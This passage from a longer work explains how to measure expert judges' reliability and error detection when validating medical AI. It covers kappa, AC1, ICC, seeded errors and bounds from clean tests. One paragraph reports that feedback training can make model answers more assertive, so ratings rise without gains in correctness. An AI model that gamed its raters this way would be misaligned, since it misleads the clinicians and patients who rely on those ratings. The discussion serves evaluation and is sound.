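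Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some recommend Gwet's AC1 instead. With two categories, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2p(1 − p), which shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided. AC1 is 0.80 for the first batch and 0.89 for the second. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) reports AC1 for this reason. In that study, two psychiatrists agreed in 90.4 per cent of 1,048 cases on whether the notes held enough information for a diagnosis.

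Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, suggest that AC1 might always be appropriate. In their example, three evaluators classified 57 clinical trials by whether the researchers had randomised individuals or whole communities. Observed agreement was 84.2 per cent and AC1 was 0.88, but kappa was only 0.04, a value Zec and colleagues regard as misleading.

Their figures suggest that the kappa reflected a real problem. The evaluators agreed that most trials had randomised individuals, but they rarely agreed on the exceptions. One evaluator never chose "community". The other two chose it four and six times, but the agreement figures imply that they both chose it for only one trial.

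The same applies to the second batch of letters. Each specialist rejected five letters, but never the same one. The company has reasonable evidence that specialists accept about 95 per cent of the letters, but none that they can recognise a bad one. Reporting only the AC1 of 0.89 would hide this. It is better to publish the four counts and include enough poor letters to find out whether the judges reject the same ones.

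Alpha and the ICC also fall when the answers being rated hardly differ. In *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* (2026), four raters scored how far AI models recognised a user's growing delusions. Alpha was 0.76 overall, but it was below zero for four models that stayed at the lowest stage throughout, even though the raters agreed most on those models. A low coefficient can therefore mean either that the judges disagreed or that the answers hardly differed, and readers need to see the ratings themselves to tell which.

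### The reanalysis of MYCIN's judges

The eight specialists who judged MYCIN and nine human prescribers did not have this problem, because they accepted only about half of the prescriptions. In 1979 Reed Letsinger, a graduate student in the MYCIN group, re-examined their 800 verdicts to see how well the specialists had agreed. *The Problem of Evaluation* reports his findings.

He first looked for judges who contradicted themselves. In 15 verdicts, a judge rejected a prescription identical to their own. In another 22, a judge gave different verdicts on identical prescriptions for the same patient. These 37 contradictions make up 4.6 per cent of the verdicts. Some may have arisen because the judges saw the doses as well as the drugs and marked a prescription down for its dose, although the researchers had told them to judge only the choice of drugs.

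Letsinger then compared every pair of judges. On average, two judges agreed on whether a prescription was acceptable 59.1 per cent of the time. The published table shows 428 acceptable verdicts out of 800, or 53.5 per cent, so the agreement expected by chance is

Pₑ = 0.535² + 0.465² ≈ 0.502

and kappa is

κ = (0.591 − 0.502) / (1 − 0.502) ≈ 0.18

The chapter gives the prescribers' average as 58.5 per cent, which doesn't match the table. The judges did only a little better than chance. On 53 of the 100 prescriptions, between three and five of the eight judges approved, so neither side had a two-thirds majority. Random voting at the same overall approval rate would have produced about 70 such splits.

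Some of these disagreements are repeats. Prescribers often chose the same drugs, and after Letsinger grouped equivalent prescriptions, there were only 4.2 different treatments per patient on average. Two judges who disagreed about one popular treatment could therefore be counted as disagreeing four times. The 59.1 per cent figure is based on about 42 separate questions rather than 100.

Letsinger hoped to find a pattern in the disagreement that he could correct for. The disagreement was spread fairly evenly across patients and prescribers, so he could not remove most of it by setting a few of them aside. Adjusting the scores of stricter judges would not have solved the problem either, because pairs of judges with similar approval rates were no more likely to agree with each other (a correlation of 0.035). He also looked for schools of thought. Judges 1, 3 and 4 tended to agree with one another,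 as did judges 2 and 6, but judge 8 agreed with all five more often than average, so the groups explained little.

A much larger study of HealthBench, by Borgohain and Mariathas, had a similar result. Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4 per cent of the variation in their verdicts. Removing the votes of seven unusually strict or lenient physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Physicians judging within their own specialty did not agree noticeably more, though the researchers had to guess each physician's specialty from the cases they had judged.

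Borgohain and Mariathas attribute the 81.8 per cent of variation that neither the physician nor the criterion explained to inconsistent judgement. This figure is too high, because some of that variation reflects real differences in whether the answers met the criteria. Physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases and marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, which gives a kappa of about 0.36, so disagreement can account for at most about 64 per cent of the variation. That is still a lot, and as with MYCIN, adjusting for how strict or lenient each judge was would barely reduce it.

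### How many raters to average

When judges give numerical scores, evaluators can average several of them. Averaging over k judges leaves the variation between answers as it was and divides the rest by k, provided the judges' errors are independent. If R is the ICC for one judge, the ICC for the average is

Rₖ = kR / [1 + (k − 1)R]

A study of advice for people with diabetes illustrates the Spearman–Brown formula. In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior British diabetes clinicians answer 144 questions from invented patients who wore glucose monitors. An AI system based on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. Three of the clinicians then scored each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They were not told who had written it, and they never scored their own answers.

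The AI averaged 4.37 and the clinicians 3.58. For overall quality, the ICC was 0.272 for one rater and 0.529 for the average of three, just as the formula predicts:

3 × 0.272 / (1 + 2 × 0.272) ≈ 0.53

The raters agreed best about empathy and about how practical the advice was (0.324 for each). They agreed least about clinical accuracy, where the ICC for one rater was 0.087. Rearranging the formula gives the number of raters needed to reach an ICC of 0.75, a common threshold for excellent reliability:

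k = 3(1 − R)/R = 3 × 0.913/0.087 ≈ 31.5

It would take 32 clinicians to score the accuracy of each answer reliably. That number is very uncertain because the confidence interval for the ICC runs from 0.007 to 0.159. The upper end would require 16 clinicians and the lower end more than 400.

The table compares this study with two others. In *A bilingual AI audiologist built through rubric-guided closed-loop engineering outperforms human audiologists* (Li, Mo and colleagues, 2026), four audiologists scored simulated consultations about hearing problems, with two scoring each consultation. In the Swiss study by Burn and colleagues, nine physicians scored 150 discharge notes written by several AI models. Burn and colleagues report alpha, which is much like an ICC for numerical scores, so the last two figures in their row are estimates.

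| What the raters scored | Raters per item | Agreement for one rater | For the average | Raters needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes answers, accuracy | 3 | 0.09 | 0.22 | 32 |
| Diabetes answers, overall | 3 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 9 |
| Discharge notes | 9 | 0.33 | 0.81 | 7 |
| Hearing consultations | 2 | 0.57 | 0.73 | 3 |

Burn and colleagues describe the agreement among their nine physicians as poor, which is true for any two physicians, but the average of all nine physicians' scores may be quite reliable. When the scores implied a preference between two models' notes, any two physicians agreed on the better one 62 to 74 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected by chance. The study also reports a Kendall's W, which measures agreement on rankings, of 0.009. With nine raters, that value would mean their rankings were slightly opposed on average. This contradicts the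 other two results, so the value is probably a mistake.

The audiologists who acted as raters agreed with each other much more than the diabetes clinicians did, but this isn't a fair comparison of how well the two groups judge. Li and colleagues' AI outscored the human audiologists in all 58 cases, by 1.35 points on average, and that gap accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation in the consultations' scores. When half the items are much better than the other half, raters can reach a high ICC by agreeing on which half is better.

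Guo and colleagues also calculated an ICC of 0.154 for the AI's answers alone and 0.045 for the clinicians' alone. The raters mostly agreed that the AI's answers were better, but they hardly agreed on which clinicians' answers were good. They also recognised the source in 81 per cent of their ratings, perhaps because the AI's answers were nearly three times as long. Some of their agreement may therefore come from recognising the AI and having similar opinions of it.

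Verbal labels for these numbers don't help much. Guo and colleagues call 0.272 "fair". *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.269 and calls it "poor", on a scale where anything below 0.40 is poor.

### What disagreement does to a test

Raters can disagree about individual answers and still produce a clear overall result. Guo and colleagues had 432 ratings of each source, so most of the random error cancelled out. The 95 per cent interval for the AI's lead ran from 0.69 to 0.87 points. A hospital could not use the same data to identify which of the AI's answers were inaccurate, although that may be what it most needs to know.

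Averaging scores doesn't remove errors that all point the same way, and a few unusual raters can change the size of a result. In the hearing study, every rater preferred the AI, by average margins ranging from 0.64 to 2.34 points. The rater with the largest preference scored only consultations in Chinese. Without that rater, the AI's lead in Chinese fell from 1.75 points to about 1.3. Li and colleagues can't tell whether this person was unusually harsh on the human audiologists or, as a native speaker, noticed more.

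When raters can only accept or reject, even random errors distort the result, because they make good and bad systems look more alike. Letsinger's extreme case was a panel whose members agree only half the time. Every prescriber would then score close to 40 out of 80, however good the prescriptions were.

Suppose that judges misjudge a share e of both good and bad answers. A system whose answers are acceptable a share t of the time will then have an observed approval rate of

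e + (1 − 2e)t

so any difference between two systems shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e. Say that 90 per cent of the doctors' referral letters are truly acceptable and 82 per cent of the AI's, and that the specialists misjudge one letter in five. They will accept about 74 per cent of the doctors' letters and 69.2 per cent of the AI's. The real gap of 8 points has become 4.8, which is inside the company's limit of five. The AI passes because the panel is unreliable.

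Collecting more letters would only measure the wrong gap more precisely. Having three specialists vote on each letter would help, because the majority is wrong only about one time in ten if their errors are independent. The expected gap then rises to 6.3 points and the AI fails. Anyone trying to show that a program is equivalent to people therefore has an incentive to accept an unreliable panel, and readers should be most suspicious of low agreement when the result is "no difference".

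The MYCIN study had enough judges to overcome part of this problem. Yu and colleagues compared the variation between prescribers with the variation between judges of the same prescriber, and the ratio (F) was 3.29. With eight judges, this implies an ICC of

(F − 1) / (F + 7) = 2.29/10.29 ≈ 0.22

for one judge's total over the ten patients, and about 0.70 for all eight judges together. The panel could therefore rank the ten prescribers tolerably well. But the student alone accounts for about half of the variation between them, so the judges were much better at telling a beginner from a specialist than at ranking the specialists.

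### Noise and differences in practice

Averaging ratings makes sense if the judges are trying to apply the same standard and sometimes make mistakes, but less so if they are applying different standards.

Jafari and colleagues found an unusually clear case of the second kind. Three psychiatrists scored 360 AI replies to invented messages about mental health, after practising with the scales together for 90 minutes. Agreement was worst on whether a reply made the AI's limits clear, with an ICC of 0.087 and an alpha of −0.203. One psychiatrist gave 92 per cent of the replies a 2 out of 5, including in 163 of the 170 cases where a colleague gave the same reply a 4.

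The two psychiatrists' scores averaged 2.1 and 3.8, and interviews afterwards showed that they had applied different standards. The stricter one gave high marks only when a reply explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The more lenient one was satisfied if the reply did not claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. A score of 3, about halfway between their averages, would represent neither view. They also disagreed more about replies on suicide than about replies on attention disorders. Jafari and colleagues suggest that the psychiatrists differed in how much risk they would tolerate and how directive they thought an AI should be.

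The interviews took place after the scoring, so the psychiatrists may have made their reasons sound tidier than they were. Carelessness is still very unlikely to explain a pattern as regular as 163 out of 170. Jafari and colleagues conclude that developers should preserve such disagreements instead of averaging them away. A simpler option for a validation study is to ask separately whether a reply says that it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. The psychiatrists would probably agree on both. Whoever deploys the system can then decide which of these to require, and state their choice.

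Other disagreements are better settled by looking up the answer than by a vote. The clinicians in the diabetes study explained 23 of their safety concerns in writing. Fifteen of these comments were about whether patients met the National Health Service's weight criteria for a class of diabetes drugs, and 13 of the 15 concerned the AI's answers.

The best way to separate noise from real differences between judges is to show them some of the same answers again a few weeks later. A judge who reverses the verdict is inconsistent. If two judges disagree and each gives the same verdict again, they probably have different standards. None of the HealthBench physicians judged the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not make this distinction. They cite a study of pathologists who re-examined breast biopsies with borderline abnormalities and agreed with their own earlier diagnosis only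 53 per cent of the time. If specialists reading referral letters were that inconsistent, there would be little point in looking for schools of thought among them.

### Agreement on a wrong answer

Low agreement limits how accurate judges can be. If their errors are random, the correlation between their scores and the true quality of the answers cannot exceed the square root of the ICC. For clinical accuracy in the diabetes study, that limit is 0.29 for one rater and 0.47 for the average of three.

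High agreement raises the limit on how accurate the judgements can be, but does not show that they are accurate. Judges can agree because they are all correct or because they all make the same mistake, and none of these statistics shows which. Geijer and colleagues distinguish reliability, which is consistency between judgements, from validity, which has to be checked against an outside standard.

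AI judges can agree closely with one another while disagreeing with human experts. In *Generating Clinical Vignettes that Preserve Cognitive Formulations* (2026), two clinical experts and three AI models rated invented case histories. The AI models agreed with one another almost perfectly, with typical coefficients above 0.93. But when the histories came from a model with no special guidance, agreement among all five raters on how well the histories portrayed the patient's sense of threat fell to 0.10. The AI models still agreed with each other but differed from the experts, so a study using only AI judges would have found excellent reliability. The experts were not always a firm standard either, since they agreed only moderately with each other on some items.

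A shared rubric can have a similar effect, as with MKA's checklists. In the hearing study, the raters scored consultations on the same 21 items that the developers had used to improve the AI. If that list omits something important, the raters can agree without considering it, and the list would not have led the developers to improve the AI in that respect.

MYCIN's developers acknowledged in *The Problem of Evaluation* that their standard gave the program credit for matching the experts' advice even when the experts were wrong. If the judges had been the five prescribers who missed a case of tuberculosis, they might have unanimously rejected the right treatment.

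## Faults in the answers that experts do not notice

Suppose an AI's referral letter says that the patient takes no blood thinners, but the patient summary lists one. A specialist reading the letter finds nothing odd in the sentence and accepts it. Five more specialists would probably accept it too. Judges miss errors like this for several reasons, and a remedy that addresses one may not address another.

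### Why errors on the page get through

Sometimes judges miss an error because they share it. MYCIN's developers called the program "correct" if it agreed with the experts, even when both were wrong, and defended this standard in *The Problem of Evaluation*. They did not think MYCIN had made a mistake if it prescribed drugs against the four most likely bacteria and the laboratory then found a rare fifth one that no expert had expected.

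That defence applies to bad luck but not to shared ignorance. Half of the prescribers in the meningitis study missed a case of tuberculosis, but it was foreseeable, since MYCIN and four others covered it.

Chandrasekaran (1983), in *On Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Systems for Medical Diagnosis*, argued that evaluators should examine a program's intermediate conclusions as well as its final answer. He proposed measuring the structure of its reasoning alongside its accuracy, mainly to predict how well the program would work in a larger field, but this can also help evaluators catch errors they would otherwise miss. The evaluators in MYCIN's first study also assessed intermediate conclusions, including which bacteria the program had identified. The judges in the meningitis study saw only the drugs and doses that each prescriber recommended. They could therefore have approved a suitable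 antibiotic that the program had chosen after mistaking one infection for another, and the same mistake could harm the next patient. Chandrasekaran also warned against the "superhuman human" fallacy, his term for holding a program to a standard that no real expert meets. MYCIN's developers avoided that fallacy when they refused to blame the program for the fifth bacterium.

Judges miss other errors because they don't have time to check for them. Some of MYCIN's first evaluators balked at the time needed to go through 15 cases properly, and in the second study some kept their booklets for more than a year. A specialist with two minutes per letter has time to read it but not to check every statement against the patient's record.

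An error may also be plausible and well written. *LLM-assisted medical documentation* gives the example of an AI suggesting that a glaucoma patient return in six months. That is a normal interval, and it is wrong only because this patient does not follow the treatment reliably and should return in three. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two of three commercial AI scribes, programs that turn recorded consultations into clinical notes, wrote up telephone consultations as if the doctor had physically examined the patient. Such a note looks ordinary to anyone who doesn't know that the consultation took place by telephone, and the halo effect may make a fluent note seem more accurate.

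Training can make such errors more common. Developers often train language models to produce answers that people rate highly. If the raters can't see an error, correcting it doesn't raise the score, but a more confident tone may. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers underestimated the errors in assertive answers, and reported preliminary evidence that training on human feedback makes answers more assertive. Ratings can therefore rise without the answers becoming more correct, and a panel that resembles the raters would have trouble noticing.

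*For the record*, a review of note-taking software, points out that to catch an omission, the reader has to recognise what is absent instead of correcting what is there. A specialist who sees only the referral letter can't tell that it leaves out one of the patient's medicines.

Finally, the work may be too advanced for even an expert judge to find the error, however long they search. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, reports a medical professor's worry that the best minds in medicine already know only a narrow area in depth, and that science will soon advance beyond what any one person can follow.

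Evaluators can often tell these causes apart by showing judges the missed error afterwards. A judge who sees it at once was probably hurried or misled by the wording. One who denies that it is an error may have the same misconception, and one who can't follow an explanation of the error isn't competent to judge that answer.

### What reviewers catch when researchers plant errors

Planting errors and counting how many experts find is the most direct way to measure how much they miss. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, did this with 12 radiologists in China. They took 100 emergency reports that three readers had checked for errors, and planted 64 errors in 50 of them. Some could change a patient's treatment, such as "left" for "right" or "fracture" for "no fracture", and others were misspellings. Every radiologist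 proofread all 100 reports.

| Radiologists | Errors caught, average | Range | Reports with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four residents | 45% | 36–53% | 2–5% |
| Four attending radiologists | 68% | 66–70% | 4–8% |
| Four senior radiologists | 81% | 72–94% | 2–5% |

In the published counts for each radiologist, fully qualified (attending) radiologists missed an average of nearly one error in three, although they were looking only for errors. Judges in a validation study would probably miss more, because their task is usually to rate the work as a whole and nobody has told them it contains errors.

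They would probably also read faster. The 12 radiologists took between 3 and 5.4 hours to read the 100 reports. According to *Large Language Model–Assisted Radiology Report Quality Assurance*, senior radiologists in large Chinese hospitals review more than 100 reports a day on average, so at the test's pace they would spend much of every working day proofreading.

The radiologists caught 62 per cent of omissions, only slightly less than the 65 per cent they caught of all errors. But a careful reader could find many of these omissions by comparing the body of the report with its conclusion, because typically the body described a finding that the conclusion failed to mention.

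*Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes an earlier test by Gertz and colleagues, which used 200 reports and similar kinds of error. Senior radiologists caught 89.3 per cent of the errors. Attending radiologists and residents together caught 80.0 per cent, whereas the residents and attending radiologists in China averaged 57 per cent. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a detection rate from another study applies to their own panel.

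Studies of AI-drafted notes have mostly relied on errors that the AI made by itself. Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, asked three clinicians to read AI summaries of medical documents alongside the originals and highlight anything important that was missing. In 38 unaided reviews, they found 50.4 per cent of the omissions, although they spent more than 11 minutes on each review. The true figure may be somewhat higher, because some of the apparent misses were probably differences of opinion. The study used an AI model, GPT-5, to determine what counted as an omission, and when two clinicians marked omissions in a sample of the documents, they didn't fully agree with GPT-5 or with each other.

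*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* is a smaller study that provides less evidence about error rates but more about which physicians miss which errors. One AI draft recorded a splint and a dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians who edited the draft removed this error, and the least experienced left it in. The AI had also left something out in six other places. When the same physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item in 21 of 36 notes. The paper's explanation is that the missing items mattered little. The omissions could equally reflect a habit that the physicians share, in which case a panel of their colleagues would not object to them either.

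Programmers seem to have a related problem with code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites one test in which 45 per cent of AI-written samples failed security checks, and other research in which developers skipped critical review and rated AI code as more secure than human code. These findings show misplaced trust, but they don't measure what share of faults a programmer would catch in a careful review.

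Litvak tested AI reviewers instead of people on research papers. He planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through general-purpose models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and all of them together caught 93. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, he had deleted the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged its absence.

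All 11 ranked systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors, which shows how much misses can overlap. If the systems had missed errors independently, the chance of all 11 missing even one of the 100 would have been under 2 per cent. Human judges with the same training may overlap just as much. Three judges who each catch 60 per cent of errors would together catch 94 per cent if their misses were independent, but nobody should assume independence without checking.

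### Estimating how many errors a panel missed

Seeded faults let evaluators correct a panel's count of errors for the ones it missed. They need two figures: the panel's sensitivity s, which is the share of seriously faulty answers that it reports, and its false-alarm rate f, which is the share of sound answers that it wrongly reports. If a share t of the system's answers really contain a serious error, the panel will on average report a share

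p = st + f(1 − t)

and rearranging gives

t = (p − f) / (s − f)

Epidemiologists use the same correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator, when a medical test misses some cases of a disease.

Suppose the panel catches 60 per cent of serious errors and flags 3 of the AI's 100 letters. If it raises no false alarms, about 5 of the 100 letters (3/0.60) contain serious errors. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the detection and false-alarm rates.

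| False-alarm rate | Panel catches 40% | Panel catches 60% | Panel catches 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.5 in 100 | 5.0 in 100 | 3.8 in 100 |
| 1% | 5.1 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| 2% | 2.6 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 3% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When serious errors are rare, a small false-alarm rate matters as much as a large loss of sensitivity. At a rate of 3 per cent, false alarms alone could explain all three reports.

Measuring such a low rate takes many sound answers. In *RadMatch* (2026), radiologists looked for errors in radiology reports without knowing which ones contained planted errors. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, they recorded only three errors, none of them significant. That is a good result, but 32 readings are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of several per cent. Evaluators also have to check that the answers they treat as sound really are. Fox and colleagues compared 98 notes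 that clinicians had written as reference answers with the transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. Their standard was strict, since a good note can leave things out, but a judge who called one of those notes faulty might well have been right.

It is usually easier to have somebody check each reported error and discard the false alarms. The formula then reduces to t = p/s. *To Err Is Human* (2025) has the figures for this calculation for an AI checker of published AI papers. The checker reported 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and people confirmed 263 of them, or 4.4 per paper. In a separate test, it caught 60 per cent of 90 planted mistakes. If it catches real mistakes equally often, the papers contain an average of about 7.3 mistakes each.

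The sensitivity is also an estimate. If the referral-letter company plants serious errors in 30 letters and the specialists catch 18, the estimated sensitivity is 60 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 42 to 78 per cent. Three confirmed reports in 100 letters would then imply about 4 to 7 faulty letters, and the range would be wider if it also allowed for chance variation in the number of reports. Narrowing the confidence interval to ten percentage points either side would take about 92 planted errors.

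A larger difficulty is that planted errors may not resemble real ones. Litvak's first planted errors were so basic that the AI models found almost all of them, and he made later ones harder, largely by deleting text. Anyone who plants errors can raise or lower the measured sensitivity by changing how hard they are to find. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), almost every AI system caught a larger share of planted errors as their severity rose. Three of the strongest systems caught between 57 and 73 per cent of the subtlest errors, while the weakest caught under 5 per cent even of blatant ones. Evaluators should therefore estimate sensitivity separately for invented facts, omissions and wrong doses, and base the planted errors on ones the system has actually made.

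Researchers who plant errors to test expert judges should have independent experts agree beforehand on how serious each error is. *RadMatch* planted only errors that were meant to be clinically significant, but the radiologists rated 71 per cent of the invented findings as insignificant. A judge who lets such an error pass may have seen it and decided it did not matter.

Seeding errors can't measure shared ignorance, because somebody has to recognise an error to plant it. If the company's advisers and its specialists all believe an outdated rule about which patients need urgent referral, no planted letter will test for that mistake, and the panel's measured sensitivity may still be excellent.

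### What improves detection

The strongest evidence suggests that more experienced judges catch more errors. In Shen and colleagues' test, senior radiologists caught 81 per cent of the errors and residents caught 45 per cent. Both groups raised about the same number of false alarms, so the seniors did not catch more simply by reporting more. Individual seniors caught between 72 and 94 per cent, which is a reason to test each panel member with seeded answers instead of relying on job titles.

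Judges need the source material to catch an error like the missing blood thinner. But Bedi and colleagues' clinicians had the source documents and still found only half the omissions, so how judges use them also matters. Fox and colleagues studied this with AI judges that read the transcript of a consultation and the resulting note. Each judge scored a sound note and a version with one planted fault. Depending on their design, judges scored the faulty version lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when the fault was an added or altered fact, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when it was an omission. Guessing at random would give 50 per cent.

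Rewording the instructions and taking votes among several judges did not solve the problem. Detection improved when the AI first listed the facts in the transcript and then checked whether each one appeared in the note. One version of this procedure detected 24.6 per cent of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 2.7 per cent of sound ones. Another detected 36.9 per cent, with 6.2 per cent false alarms. Both still missed most omissions, especially when the note mentioned the missing fact elsewhere. Human judges could do the same by using the patient summary to list what a referral letter must contain before they read the letter. The experiment did not measure how much this would help them, but the method would be easy to test with seeded letters.

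Experts may not agree on the list of what every letter has to include. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed 250 possible omissions that software had found in AI-written hospital summaries. At least one of them thought the omission was clinically meaningful in 141 cases, but both thought so in only 71. The company would need to settle the list before it could hold either the program or the specialists to it.

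Giving judges more time is less certain to help. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent, so review clearly helps. But misheard words often look wrong on the page, and Bedi and colleagues' result suggests that even 11 minutes is not enough to notice that something is missing. An evaluator could test whether time is the obstacle by giving half the judges twice as long with the same seeded answers.

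AI systems review answers faster than people do, and the best now catch about as many planted errors as good human reviewers. DeepSeek-R1 found 61 per cent of the errors in Shen and colleagues' reports, and 84 per cent after it had seen six example reports. Helping experts to do better is a harder test. In another 37 of Bedi and colleagues' reviews, software marked passages that the summary had probably left out. The clinicians then highlighted 60.3 per cent of the omissions, compared with 50.4 per cent without help, but the difference could be due to chance. The figure rises to 79.0 per cent if the software's own marks are counted too, and reviewing took no longer. However, this assumes that clinicians would act on every correct mark, and they highlighted only about half of the passages that the software had marked.

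Checking false alarms takes up much of the time that AI critique saves. When DeepSeek-R1 checked 800 ordinary reports, it flagged 207 as containing errors, and 117 of those (57 per cent) did. In the test with planted errors, 92 per cent of its flags were correct. Real errors were rarer than planted ones, which by itself raises the share of alarms that are false, but the model also raised false alarms on about 11 per cent of the ordinary reports, compared with 5 per cent in the test. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) more than doubled the share of correct alarms, without catching fewer errors, by having a model recheck its findings before passing them on.

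Longer work takes experts more effort to check. One version of GPT-5.5 made 704 comments on Litvak's ten papers and found 66 of the planted errors. Many of the other comments may have been sound, since the papers also had faults that were not planted, but an expert would have to read about 70 comments per paper to know. Some would be mistaken in ways that are hard to detect. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) collects scientists' complaints about AI reviews of published papers. One AI reviewer misquoted a paper and then criticized the misquotation. Another relied on the figure 281 in the main text, which was a typing error for 69,281. The supplementary material would have revealed the error.

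An AI critic trained on experts' verdicts may share the experts' mistaken beliefs. In that case, only evidence from another source, such as a laboratory result, can reveal the error.

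## Faults the test never brings out

Even judges who never miss an error can find errors only in the answers they read. If the referral-letter program confuses two similar drug names in one letter out of 200, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.995⁶⁰) that none of the sixty letters in the company's test contains this mistake. At that rate, a hospital that receives 10,000 such letters a year would get about 50 that name the wrong drug.

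### What a clean test can show

A test with no serious errors puts an upper limit on how often the system fails, but the limit is loose when the test is small. If the system makes a serious error in a share p of cases, the chance of n cases without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean test is the 95 per cent upper bound:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works for large n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. If judges catch only a share s of serious errors, the bound becomes p/s.

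| Cases with no serious error reported | Upper bound, perfect judges | Upper bound, judges who catch 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 43% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 8.1% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.17% |

The drugs MYCIN recommended covered the organism in all ten meningitis cases. The program could still have failed in up to a quarter of similar cases, based on the figures in the first row.

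A hospital that will accept a serious error in at most one letter per thousand needs about 3,000 letters with no serious errors. At two minutes each, a specialist would spend 100 hours reading them. If one letter contained a serious error, the upper bound on the error rate would rise to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of letters read, and the hospital would need about 4,700 letters for the same assurance.

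These bounds also assume that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the system will meet.

### Fewer cases, better chosen

Testers who know how a system reaches its answers can pick cases that exercise each part of it. Knauf and colleagues tried this on the Ornithologist, a program with 71 if-then rules that identifies 65 kinds of bird from up to 14 observations. If length is recorded in steps of a tenth of an inch, the observations can combine in 35,108,736,000 ways.

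Most of those combinations are redundant. If a rule applies to birds between 20 and 24 inches long, the program treats 21 and 22 inches alike, and one test covers both. The method searches the rules for the values at which a conclusion can change, and tests each of them and the values just below and above it. It then combines these values across the observations and drops any case that another case makes unnecessary, which left 317 cases.

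The researchers then planted 36 errors in the rules to see how many the 317 cases would expose. They had no bird expert, so they used the original program's answers as the standard. An error counted as found if at least one case made the altered program answer differently from the original. Because this comparison acts as a perfect judge, the experiment measures only how well the cases expose errors, not whether human judges would notice them. The cases exposed 26 of the 36 errors, or 72 per cent. If human judges had recognised 60 per cent of those, the whole test would have found only about 43 per cent of the planted errors.

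Minor changes to the procedure for generating cases would have exposed nine of the ten missed errors. The tenth revealed a more serious gap. The program named a bird in all 317 cases, and this error appeared only with another 1,063 cases in which the program reached no conclusion. Without such cases, testers can miss a program's failure to identify a bird it should recognise. Similarly, a program that writes referral letters might produce no letter from a patient summary, and a panel that reads only finished letters would never see that failure.

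Knauf and colleagues expected to cut the resulting 1,380 cases to 345 by dropping the less important ones. They estimated that three experts would need six person-weeks in total to answer the remaining cases and rate the answers, and that the whole exercise would cost $25,800. They did not measure how many of the planted errors the smaller set would expose. The method also has trouble detecting knowledge that is missing from the rules. If two species differ in a way that no rule mentions, the method doesn't prompt testers to try both sides of the difference.

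Testers can use this method only if they can read the rules. A language model is a neural network, which stores what it has learned in billions of numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers where the model's answers will change, so testers have to guess which cases it will treat alike.

### Right once and wrong the next time

Those guesses are often wrong. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 families of four. Those in a family call for the same skill but differ in details such as names, word order or layout. Each model answered every question six times.

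The five best models were right on 96 to 98 per cent of single tries. Kelly and colleagues then worked out how often a model would get an entire family right four times over, which takes 16 correct answers. By that measure the same five models averaged 86 per cent. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the five, fell from 91 to 63 per cent.

If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97 per cent of the time would meet the standard of sixteen correct answers in a row only 61 per cent of the time. The best models did better because their errors were concentrated on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and half from questions that it sometimes got right.

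Running each case once often misses errors that appear in only some runs. If the letter-writing program makes a mistake in one out of five drafts from a certain patient summary, a single draft has a 20 per cent chance of revealing it, and five drafts have a 67 per cent chance. Repeats do not replace new cases, though, because five clean drafts for each of sixty patients lower the upper bound on the error rate less than 300 clean letters about 300 patients would.

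The families show how hard it is to guess which cases are alike. When one of the 12 best models made a mistake in a family, it usually did so on one of the four questions and got the other three right on all six tries. In one family about spatial reasoning, the models failed one version of the question in 78 of 108 attempts, but failed the other three versions only 11 times in total. The researchers had checked that all four required the same reasoning. A tester who assumed the four were equivalent and kept one at random would have had a three in four chance of dropping the version that caused most of the failures. Comparing several models would not have helped much either, because 15 of the 18 failed on that version.

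These failure rates are higher than the models' rates on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of a handful of earlier models had got wrong. The results also do not show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 91 per cent of the original questions in these families correctly, which is below the best models' score on single tries, and nobody asked them the same question twice.

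The results also depend on settings that a buyer might change to save money. Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered every question correctly in 68 per cent of question families when it reasoned at length, but in only 35 per cent when it reasoned briefly, although with either setting it could solve at least one question in nearly every family. A panel's verdict on the model reasoning at length would therefore be a poor guide to how it performs when reasoning briefly.

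### From actors to patients

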